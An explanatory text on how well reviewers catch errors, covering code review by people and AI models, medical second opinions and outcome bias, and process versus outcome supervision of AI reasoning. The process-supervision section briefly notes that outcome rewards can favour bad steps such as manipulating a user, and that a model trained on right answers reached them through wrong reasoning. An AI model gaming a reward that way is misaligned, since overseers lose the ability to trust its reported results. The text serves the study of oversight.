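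Finding defects was the most popular reason for doing reviews, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. But only 78 of the 570 comments, or 14%, were about defects. Most of these were about small logical errors, such as a wrong condition, and only six were about higher-level problems. The largest group, 29% of the comments, suggested improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused lines. The next largest group was questions and answers about what the change was for.

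Bacchelli and Bird think that reviewers found few deep defects because they didn't understand the changes well enough. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that required the most understanding. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. Some interviewees admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in code that was not their own. In the shop example, likewise, a colleague who had written `reorder.py` would probably have spotted the problem at once.

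The 14% is a share of comments, so it doesn't show whether reviewers miss most defects. That depends on the hit rate, which is the share of defects they find. Suppose the 78 comments pointed to 78 different defects. The hit rate would be 98% if the changes contained 80 defects in total, and 10% if they contained 800. The comments would be the same in both cases, because reviewers don't comment on defects they miss.

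Some defects that reviewers miss are recorded later, when somebody fixes them. Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), was tested on such defects. Its developers collected bugs from the latest 1,000 changes labelled as fixes, and the system found 53.6% of them when it reviewed the code that had introduced them. They suggest that this is in some sense already better than human reviewers, who had missed all of these bugs.

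That comparison is unfair to the people, because the test consists entirely of bugs they missed, so they score zero however good they are. If people catch 90 bugs out of 100 and the system finds 5 of the other 10, the test doesn't measure how many of the 90 the system would have caught. Still, the system finds many bugs that people overlook, which is good evidence that it would be useful as a second reviewer if it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

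Records of changes written by AI agents are even harder to interpret. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) describes 6,819 such changes that projects had accepted, of which only 1,501 had any review comments. A change without comments may have had a careful reader who found nothing wrong, or no reader at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that among agent-written changes with a recorded review, 58% had been reviewed only by AI systems, 34% by both AI systems and people, and 8% only by people. For human-written changes in the same projects, people alone did 25% of the reviews.

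People seem to spend more effort reviewing AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The code may have had more faults, the reviewers may have been more suspicious, or the replies may have been less satisfactory. To learn how well anyone catches defects in AI-written code, researchers again need changes whose defects they know.

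### People, a model and the two together

OpenAI ran an early study of this kind. ChatGPT's training depended on people rating its answers, and the company worried that the raters were missing errors in its code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review such code and compared it with the contractors who did the rating.

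Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They were supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for the models. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code without help, taking about 50 minutes per review. Raters judged whether each review mentioned the bug. They had the bug's description but did not know who had written the review.

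CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked the specialist knowledge a task required, and some bugs were hard to find.

The models also invented more problems than people did. In a second set of tasks, with natural errors that a person had already spotted, CriticGPT's reviews contained far more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than reviews by people. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and more than people alone. The teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT but more than people alone.

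The way the teams worked helps explain this. Contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add new ones. They often kept or deleted comments but added them less often. So they mostly judged individual criticisms, and they removed some of the false ones without losing many of the true ones. They seem to have been better at checking criticisms than at thinking of them. This gives some support to the idea that a weaker judge can do well once someone stronger has pointed out the suspicious step.

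The advantage disappeared when the critic couldn't find the flaw either. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and could not run the code. Comments from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help them. The model had needed many attempts to solve these problems correctly, and a single critique usually missed the bug in a wrong solution.

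Each program in these tests was also short and contained in one file, so a bug like the one in the shop's program could not have come up. The study therefore gives little evidence of how well the same teams would review changes to a large system.

### AI reviewers and AI-written changes

By 2026, AI reviewers could search a whole program and run its tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Anthropic models this access and asked each to review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. All the changes had passed the tests of a standard benchmark. Using stricter tests and a further check of every case, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

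Each model reviewed every change at several levels of "effort", a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The table counts a few unreadable verdicts as rejections.

| Model | Effort | Hit rate (55 wrong changes) | False alarm rate (35 correct changes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 55% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 6% |
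| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 51% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 49% | 11% |

More effort raised the hit rate of all three models with little change in false alarms, so it improved their judgment and did not just make them object more often. But even the best reviewer accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes. Shen and colleagues estimate that if one in six submitted changes is wrong, review by Opus at high effort raises the share that are correct from 83% of submitted changes to 91% of accepted ones.

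The reviewers could open any file, so lack of access cannot explain these misses. The misses also don't look random, since Opus gave the same verdict every time when it reviewed 20 of the changes again at high effort. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%, but a second review by the same model would probably miss most of the same defects.

Opus had apparently seen many of Django's official fixes during training, but remembering them did not seem to help. In reviews that drew on this memory, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in the others. Perhaps it approved changes that resembled the fix it remembered without checking the differences, or the wrong changes in those reviews may just have been harder to judge.

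The reference standard is also open to doubt. For 32 of the 55 "wrong" changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer who accepted one of these may have been right. Excluding them leaves only 23 wrong changes, too few to show clearly that more effort helps. In every setting, the models did best on the changes that clearly failed to meet the request, but there were only six. The hit rates in the table are therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

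*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test with planted defects, which make it clearer what the reviewer should have found. Of 65 defects inserted into a scientific program, 47 reached an AI reviewer. Depending on the model used, the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of those 47 and rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most of these supposedly sound changes, much like the developers who reported both more real and more imaginary vulnerabilities.

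Most of those rejections named real weaknesses, though, so many of the "false alarms" were partly deserved. An experimenter who plants a defect knows about that one fault but can't be sure the code has no others. The best reviewer's hit rate was 98%, but it may not catch natural errors at as high a rate. A planted defect is a change to working code, whereas an agent that has misunderstood its task may write code that is consistently wrong, with nothing that looks out of place.

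People who know a program well still object to many changes that pass its tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects, the people who decide which changes their project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. Their reasons for refusing changes included failure to solve the problem, poor style and, as in the shop's program, damage to other code.

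The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. If the original decisions were right, the maintainers' false alarm rate was 32%. Much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable.

METR allowed for this strictness by measuring the AI systems against the maintainers' 68% approval rate for human-written changes. Even so, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The agents tested dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to criticism, as a human author normally would, so newer agents in ordinary use may do much better. The results are good evidence that passing the tests overstated the quality of the tested agents' work. They are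 much weaker evidence about any single change, because the same maintainers would have rejected about a third of the human work that their own projects had accepted.

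## Second opinions and peer judgment in medicine

Doctors who review a colleague's decision often disagree with it, as the maintainers in METR's study did. In a second opinion, another clinician judges one decision in a patient's care, usually a diagnosis or a proposed treatment. The second clinician normally has at least as much training as the first, so studies of second opinions show how well people judge single steps they could have done themselves.

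A second opinion shows whether two doctors agree, but it doesn't by itself show how accurate either one is. Suppose two doctors judge whether the same patients have a certain disease, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 68% of cases, because both are right in 64% and both wrong in 4%. They would agree just as often if one were right 90% of the time and the other 72.5%, and the agreement rate wouldn't show which doctor was more accurate. Finding that out requires a reference standard, which in medicine is often just another doctor's opinion.

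### Who decides which opinion was right?

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the initial and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians referred to the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, in 2009 and 2010. The two diagnoses were the same in 36 cases. In 188, the final diagnosis was a better defined version of the first, and in 62, just over a fifth, it was distinctly different.

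In its announcement, Mayo Clinic treated these differences as a measure of diagnostic error and stressed that as many as 88% of such patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. That seems unfair to the referring clinicians. A nurse who writes "joint pain, cause unclear" and sends the patient to a specialist has made no mistake if the specialist then names the disease. The 62 different diagnoses are better evidence of error, but the reference standard was Mayo's own final diagnosis, which assumes the clinic was right whenever the two disagreed. It probably was right in most of these cases, since it could order more tests and build on the first clinician's work, but that means the differences partly reflect better information rather than better judgment. Clinicians also tend to refer the patients who puzzle them, so the figure of one in five doesn't apply to ordinary diagnoses.

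The sample included every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and an equal number referred by physicians, who train for much longer. The results did not differ significantly between these groups. Perhaps each group refers the cases it finds hard, in which case the physicians' patients may have been harder to diagnose.

A national programme in the United States let employees ask for a free second opinion. In 2011 and 2012 it completed 6,791 of them, with specialists working from summaries of the patients' medical records. The specialists recommended a different diagnosis in about 15% of cases and a different treatment in about 37%. Nurses recorded whether each second opinion had confirmed, clarified or changed the first, and physicians estimated how much the change mattered, but there was no reference standard and nobody established which opinion was correct. *Second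 Opinions Helpful, But Value In Outcomes Not Yet Proven* reports that Hardeep Singh, who has co-authored research on second opinions, asked which diagnosis was the real one and added, "Or maybe both are wrong". Among the patients who answered a survey, 95% were satisfied but only 61% planned to follow the recommendations, so at least a third were satisfied but had no plan to follow the advice.

The programme's specialists disagreed with treatments far more often than with diagnoses. This makes sense, because the value of an operation depends on how the surgery and recovery go, while whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on what the doctor does next. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review of earlier research, describes a similar pattern in a study by Lenza and colleagues. The first and second opinions gave the same diagnosis for 53% of patients, but agreed about the need for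 surgery in only 143 of 425 cases and about the procedure in 66. Another study in the review found 96% agreement on diagnosis, so these figures depend heavily on which patients the researchers include and perhaps on how finely they divide the diagnoses.

A later test can sometimes show which clinician was right. In *Diagnostic discordance between referral impressions, clinical assessment, and final electrodiagnostic findings*, a consultant recorded a diagnosis for each of 101 patients before electrical tests of their nerves and muscles. The consultant's diagnosis matched the final one in 72 cases and the referring clinician's in 35. Only the consultant matched in 44 cases, so both matched in 28, only the referring clinician in 7, and neither in 22. When exactly one was right, it was the consultant about six times out of seven, but both were wrong in more than a fifth of all cases. The comparison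 slightly disadvantages the referring clinicians, because a match required the same diagnostic code, and a vaguer referral could count as wrong even when the tests supported it. Whoever made the final diagnosis may also have known what the consultant expected.

### One slide, many pathologists

In pathology, a second doctor can examine exactly the same evidence as the first. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) sent each of 115 American pathologists a set of 60 slides, drawn from 240 breast biopsies. The pathologists worked independently and without a time limit. They sorted the slides into four categories: benign; atypia, meaning abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early growth still confined to the milk ducts; and invasive cancer.

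The reference standard was the consensus of three internationally recognised experts. They first read all 240 cases independently and were unanimous on 180, then settled the rest in discussion. The table shows how often the participants and the experts' first readings agreed with that consensus.

| Consensus diagnosis | Participants agreed | Experts' first readings agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
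| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All cases | 75% | 90% |

Part of the experts' advantage comes from the method, since the consensus developed from their own first readings. Elmore and colleagues also note that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' diagnoses do. When they used a different standard for 17 cases in which the experts had initially disagreed and most participants had favoured another diagnosis, the overall results hardly changed. So the participants did disagree with one another, regardless of whose diagnoses were correct, mostly in the middle of the scale, where the tissue changes gradually but the categories have sharp boundaries.

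The study deliberately included many cases of atypia, which make up only 4% to 10% of ordinary breast biopsies. Suppose 1,000 ordinary biopsies contain 630 benign cases, 70 of atypia, 70 of DCIS and 230 of invasive cancer. At the study's error rates, pathologists would diagnose atypia about 99 times, and the panel would agree with about 34 of those diagnoses. Most of the others would be benign cases, because those are so common. The true rate of agreement is probably higher, because everyday benign slides may be easier than those in the test. Still, the calculation supports Elmore and colleagues' advice that patients may want a second opinion on atypia before starting closer surveillance or preventive drugs.

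The pathologists had some sense of when they might be wrong. They would have liked a second opinion on 2,451 of the 6,900 readings, and they agreed with the panel on 63% of those and 82% of the rest. As a flag for disagreement with the panel, the wish for a second opinion had a hit rate of about 53% and a false alarm rate of about 30%. A laboratory that sent only the doubtful slides to a second reader would double-check about a third of its work but miss nearly half of the disagreements.

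Skill and practice made a modest difference. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read at least 20, though only nine pathologists read that many. Special training seems to matter more for skin lesions. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* reports that general pathologists misclassified 66% of the thinnest invasive melanomas, compared with 44% for pathologists with training in skin disease. The standard was again an expert consensus.

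Second opinions can reduce such errors without removing them. *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection of ER, PR*, a Chinese study of laboratory tests on breast tumours, found that agreement with reference scores rose from 81% for single readings to 91% with second opinions. For one sample, however, 83% of single readings were wrong, and 46% were still wrong after a second opinion.

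### Was the colleague at fault?

Hospitals also ask doctors to judge whether a colleague's care was good enough. The reviewer reads the notes of a patient who has died and decides whether better care would have prevented the death. This is harder than reading a slide, because the reviewer has to imagine what would have happened if the doctor had acted differently.

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, reviewed 23 studies of judgments about whether hospital deaths were preventable. In one of these studies, Hayward and Hofer (2001) reported on 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for American veterans. Reviewers rated on a five-point scale whether optimal care would have prevented each death. The reliability of a single review was 0.34, meaning that only about a third of the variation in ratings came from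 differences between the cases. The rest came from differences between reviewers or from individual reviewers' inconsistency.

Other studies used kappa, a similar measure that is 0 if reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. For preventable deaths it ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. Reviewers can still agree on most cases when kappa is this low. Suppose two reviewers each judge 6% of deaths to be preventable, with a kappa of 0.34. They will give the same verdict in about 93% of cases, mostly because both judge the death not preventable. But when the first judges a death preventable, the second will agree only 38% of the time, so a doctor facing that verdict would have good reason to ask for another review.

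More reviews help, at a rate that a standard formula describes. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single review has a reliability of 0.35, it takes 8 reviews to reach a reliability of 0.8 and 17 to reach 0.9. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues give the same range for the number of reviews a hospital would need before it could confidently impose sanctions over a single case, which is more than any hospital is likely to do routinely.

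An overall rate can look reassuring even when the individual judgments behind it are unreliable. In a critique of Hayward and Hofer's study, published in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001), the writer suspected that many of the reviewers wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that medical error was less common than people claimed. He was still struck that they judged 6% of the deaths preventable, close to the 8% in an earlier study. The agreement might mean that the true rate is about 6% to 8%, or that both groups were wrong by similar amounts.

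There is a reason to suspect the second explanation. *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty* (Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania, 2007) found that a single reviewer tends to overestimate the likelihood of errors, and that combining several reviewers is more accurate. This is probably because errors are rare, so even a reviewer who isn't biased against anybody can wrongly flag more cases than he correctly flags. Suppose 3% of deaths are preventable, and a reviewer flags 70% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 deaths, he correctly flags 21 and wrongly flags about 49, so he reports a rate of 7% instead of 3%.

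Choosing more experienced reviewers may not help much. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed reports of 48 mishaps. They agreed more than chance would explain about whether the care was appropriate and whether human error was involved. Neither their years in practice nor their experience of reviewing mishaps appeared to affect their agreement. But agreement beyond chance can still be weak, and experienced reviewers could still have been more accurate, since reviewers who share a mistaken belief also agree.

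### Knowing how it turned out

Everyone who reviews a hospital death knows that the patient died. This exposes reviewers to outcome bias, which is rating a decision better or worse because one knows how it turned out, as Alekhine may have done in his chess notes.

Baron and Hershey (1988) reported the classic experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They gave 20 undergraduates short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a man of 55 has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Each student rated the decision in both versions, with other cases in between, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

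| Decision | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if the patient died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The students could not have performed the operations, but they could judge the decisions because the description gave them the relevant odds. The odds and the quality of the decision were the same in both versions. Across all pairs of cases, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time, and both equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect of the outcome look smaller than it was.

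Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but as a group those seven were still biased. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher on average.

In another experiment, Baron and Hershey told people that the hospital's staff, not the physician who made the decision, carried out the procedure, so people had no reason to suspect that the physician had botched it. The effect was smaller but still there. They also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the description could not have left out anything relevant. A man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even if he took the $200, the outcome of the gamble affected their ratings, which averaged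 15.1 when they learned that he would have lost and 9.3 when he would have won.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when told that the operation succeeded than when told that it failed. If ratings follow bell curves, someone told of a success will rate the decision higher than someone told of a failure about 71% to 78% of the time. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations, but that estimate is imprecise because there were few such people.

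### Experts are not immune

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether a patient's outcome affects how doctors judge care in their own specialty. They took 21 real cases in which something had gone wrong under anaesthesia, causing temporary injury in some and permanent injury in others. For each case they wrote a second version that was identical except for a plausible injury of the opposite kind. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

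When Caplan and colleagues changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points, and it rose by 28 points when they made the opposite change. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. An effect of that size can reverse a majority. If 70 of 100 reviewers approved of the care when the injury was temporary, a fall of 31 points would leave 39 who approved of the same care when the injury was permanent.

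Some of this may have been sensible. A case summary never contains everything, and a permanent injury could be a sign that the anaesthetist reacted more slowly than the notes suggest. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of reasoning when the decision-maker may have known things that the judge does not. Suppose a judge thinks that 80% of a doctor's decisions are good, that good decisions end badly 8% of the time and that poor ones do so 40% of the time. After one bad result, he should lower his confidence that this decision was good from 80% to 44%. But if he knows exactly what the doctor knew and has concluded that the decision was good, the bad result should not change his mind.

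Judges who understand a decision poorly therefore have more reason to rely on its outcome, especially, as Baron and Hershey note, when the decision-maker has a motive to deceive them. But people rely on outcomes even when they already have all the relevant information, as with the roulette wheel. Caplan's anaesthetists fall somewhere in between. They had expert knowledge and a summary of the facts, and it seems unlikely that knowing the severity of an injury added enough information to justify a swing of about 30 points.

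A hospital could limit the bias by cutting the notes off at the moment of the decision and including the records of patients who recovered. Reviewers would then have to judge the decision on what the doctor knew. They would also see poor decisions that turned out well, which a review of deaths misses. This would cost more than reviewing deaths alone, and cutting off the notes would often remove later evidence about the decision.

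### From single deaths to whole hospitals

Hospitals could avoid these judgments by comparing results instead. Many health systems publish standardised mortality rates, which compare the number of deaths with the number expected given how ill the patients were. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that these rates can rank hospitals by quality of care, because so few deaths are preventable. In most of the larger recent studies, the share was roughly 3% to 6%, and if Forster and colleagues are right about single reviewers, the true share may be lower.

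A hospital can make twice as many fatal mistakes as another without standing out in the mortality figures. Suppose two hospitals treat equally ill patients. At the first, 1,000 patients die in a year, 30 of whom better care would have saved. The second makes twice as many fatal mistakes, so 60 of its patients die needlessly, in addition to the 970 whom nobody could have saved. Its total is 1,030 deaths, only 3% more. Chance alone typically moves a yearly total of this size up or down by about 32, and a 3% error in estimating how ill the patients were would also be enough to hide the difference.

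Reviewing individual deaths can tell the two hospitals apart with fewer deaths than comparing totals, even if the reviewers are mediocre. Comparing totals would take about 9,000 deaths per hospital, or nine years of data, for the difference to exceed twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If reviewers could identify preventable deaths perfectly, about 420 reviews per hospital would be enough. With the reviewer described earlier, who catches 70% of preventable deaths and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it would take about 1,700. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimate only 200 to 300 reviews per hospital, but they use a different criterion and had to rely on a single study to estimate how much hospitals vary.

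Reviewers who are too unreliable to justify condemning one doctor can still help to rank hospitals if they are equally strict with each, as with the chess engine that ranked world champions. Outcome bias also distorts the ranking less than it distorts judgments of individual doctors. Every patient under review has died, so knowing the outcome should make reviewers harsher towards each hospital by roughly the same amount. But a reviewer may still condemn an individual doctor for care they would have approved if the patient had lived.

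## Process supervision: people and models label the steps of AI reasoning

When a language model solves a mathematics problem in writing, developers can give it feedback on only the final answer (*outcome supervision*) or on each step (*process supervision*). Hospitals face much the same choice when they compare death rates or review single decisions. A program can check final answers against an answer key at almost no cost. At first, people had to judge the steps, and one research team collected 800,000 of these judgments.

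### From labelled steps to a chosen solution

A *process reward model* is a language model that estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct. Developers train an ordinary language model on many solutions with labelled steps to predict the label at the end of each step. An *outcome reward model* instead learns to predict whether the final answer is right.

The simplest use of either kind of reward model is to choose among solutions. Another model, the generator, writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the developers keep the one with the highest score ("best of N"). A process reward model usually scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each step being correct. If errors are independent, this product is the probability that every step is correct.

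Suppose a shop takes 20% off a price and adds £6 for delivery, and the customer pays £54. What was the original price? Here are two solutions with invented probabilities.

| Solution A | Probability | Solution B | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The discounted price plus £6 is £54. | 0.99 | The discounted price plus £6 is £54. | 0.99 |
| So the discounted price is £48. | 0.98 | So the discounted price is £48. | 0.98 |
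| That is 80% of the original price. | 0.97 | To undo the discount, add 20% of £48. | 0.15 |
| The original price was 48/0.8 = £60. | 0.98 | The original price was £57.60. | 0.90 |
| **Score** | **0.92** | **Score** | **0.13** |

The reward model correctly picks A. But multiplying the step probabilities penalises long solutions. A correct solution with 20 steps at 0.97 each scores 0.54, so it would lose to a short solution whose only doubtful step is at 0.6. Developers can avoid this by using the lowest step probability as the score, although in practice the choice between the two methods seems to matter little.

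### Similar answers, different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school word problems. One model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision because the model learns every step. Another learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each model then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model decided the answer.

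| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

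The two kinds of training led to similar final accuracy, but the model trained only on right answers reasoned worse. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. This model gave the right answer, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

The outcome reward model learned only from final answers, yet its predictions unexpectedly agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In other tasks, a bad step such as manipulating a user can improve the measured result.

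### A much larger set of labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, a stronger model derived from GPT-4, and many more labels. Labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. The data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

For most of the project, the labellers stopped at the first wrong step. This made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer, because both methods then gave the same information about a correct solution, and process supervision added only the location of the first mistake in a wrong one. It also spared the labellers from deciding how to label later steps that followed logically from a wrong one.

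Lightman and colleagues mostly showed the labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but got a high score from the current process reward model. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions, so labelling them was likely to improve it. In a smaller experiment, one label on a solution chosen this way improved the model about as much as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

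They tested the finished model on 500 problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. The solution it ranked highest had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, or 77.6% when they scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. It clearly beat an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, it chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for voting.

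These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the outcome model learned from a different and much larger set of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. One series learned from the large process reward model's step labels, another from that model's verdict on each whole solution, and a third from whether the final answer was right. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Since they beat even the large model's verdicts on whole solutions, knowing where the error was helped more than knowing only that there was one.

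This may also explain Uesato's different result. In the small-scale experiment, a little process supervision was about as good as a lot of outcome supervision, and step labels showed an advantage when both had plenty of data. But a model supplied the step labels, so the experiment shows that accurate locations of errors are useful for training without showing that people can provide them.

### Could the labellers have solved the problems?

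Uesato and colleagues gave their labellers each problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to identify the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it contained false information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution, so the definition mixed the step's own correctness with its value for reaching the solution.

To qualify, candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers agreed. Only 21 of 91 candidates joined the pool. Most adults can solve grade-school problems, so many of the others could probably have solved these but still didn't judge the solutions well enough, perhaps because they were careless. The researchers later discarded the work of four of the 21 because they agreed with other labellers less than 75% of the time.

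The remaining labellers agreed on the first wrong step in 92% of the training solutions that two people had checked. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same solutions to decide which labellers to remove. Agreement was much weaker when the final answer was right. Two labellers gave the same verdict on 87% of such solutions, but mostly because both found nothing wrong, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. If both reported mistakes equally often, these figures imply that when one reported a mistake, the other did so only about four times in ten.

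The estimates of bad reasoning are therefore uncertain. The two labellers never rejected the same solution from the model with the lowest rate, 3.4%. The main comparison is more reliable. With majority voting, both labellers rejected 7.9% of the right-answer solutions from the model trained only on right answers and 4.8% of those from the model trained on human solutions. At least one labeller rejected 31.7% and 18.0%, respectively.

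The labellers for PRM800K worked with the data company Scale. Before joining the main phase, each had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers also mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each round of work and removed labellers whose work slipped too far in quality. The labellers saw the final answer to every problem but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. Lightman and colleagues give no rate of agreement between labellers.

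Neither study tested people who could not solve the problems. Nobody asked the labellers to solve them first, and both groups had help that the supervisor of a stronger AI system would often lack. About 86% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a wrong answer, so the labellers usually knew there was a mistake to find. The researchers also discarded labels from solutions that a labeller could not finish judging, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

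The studies show that people who know the answer can label steps well enough to train a useful model. This requires less accuracy than approving single steps, because a model learns from thousands of labels and random mistakes largely cancel out, as they do in ranking. However, the model also learns the mistakes that most labellers share. Studies could easily test the labellers directly by having them attempt each problem and label its steps without seeing the answer, then comparing the labels of those who solved it with the labels of those who didn't.

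### Letting a model finish the solution

Labelling by hand is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a language model. This model, called the completer, takes a solution cut off after a given step and finishes it eight times. A "hard" label marks the step as good if at least one of the eight attempts reaches the known answer. A "soft" label is the share of attempts that do.

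In this way they labelled about 440,000 solutions without anyone reading a step. They trained a process reward model on the hard labels and used it to choose among 256 solutions per problem from each of three generators. On a set of competition problems, it beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model for every generator, by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. They also used it to train Mistral-7B, a small model, whose accuracy on such problems rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with rewards from an outcome model raised it to 31.3%.

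Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. This is the step's value, and here it depends on the completer. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds from there only 5% of the time. The probability that all eight attempts fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the method will usually label the correct step as bad. Now suppose a step is wrong, but the completer ignores or repairs the mistake 20% of the time. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the method will usually label the wrong step as good. With more attempts, the method would label more correct steps as good, but also more wrong ones.

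### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) directly tests how often a model judges steps correctly. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A model must identify that step or classify the whole solution as correct. Having a model choose the best of N solutions doesn't measure how well it judges steps, because the choice counts as correct whenever the final answer is correct.

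Its score, called F1, is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first mistake and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts everything scores zero, whereas a plain average of a and b would give it 50%.

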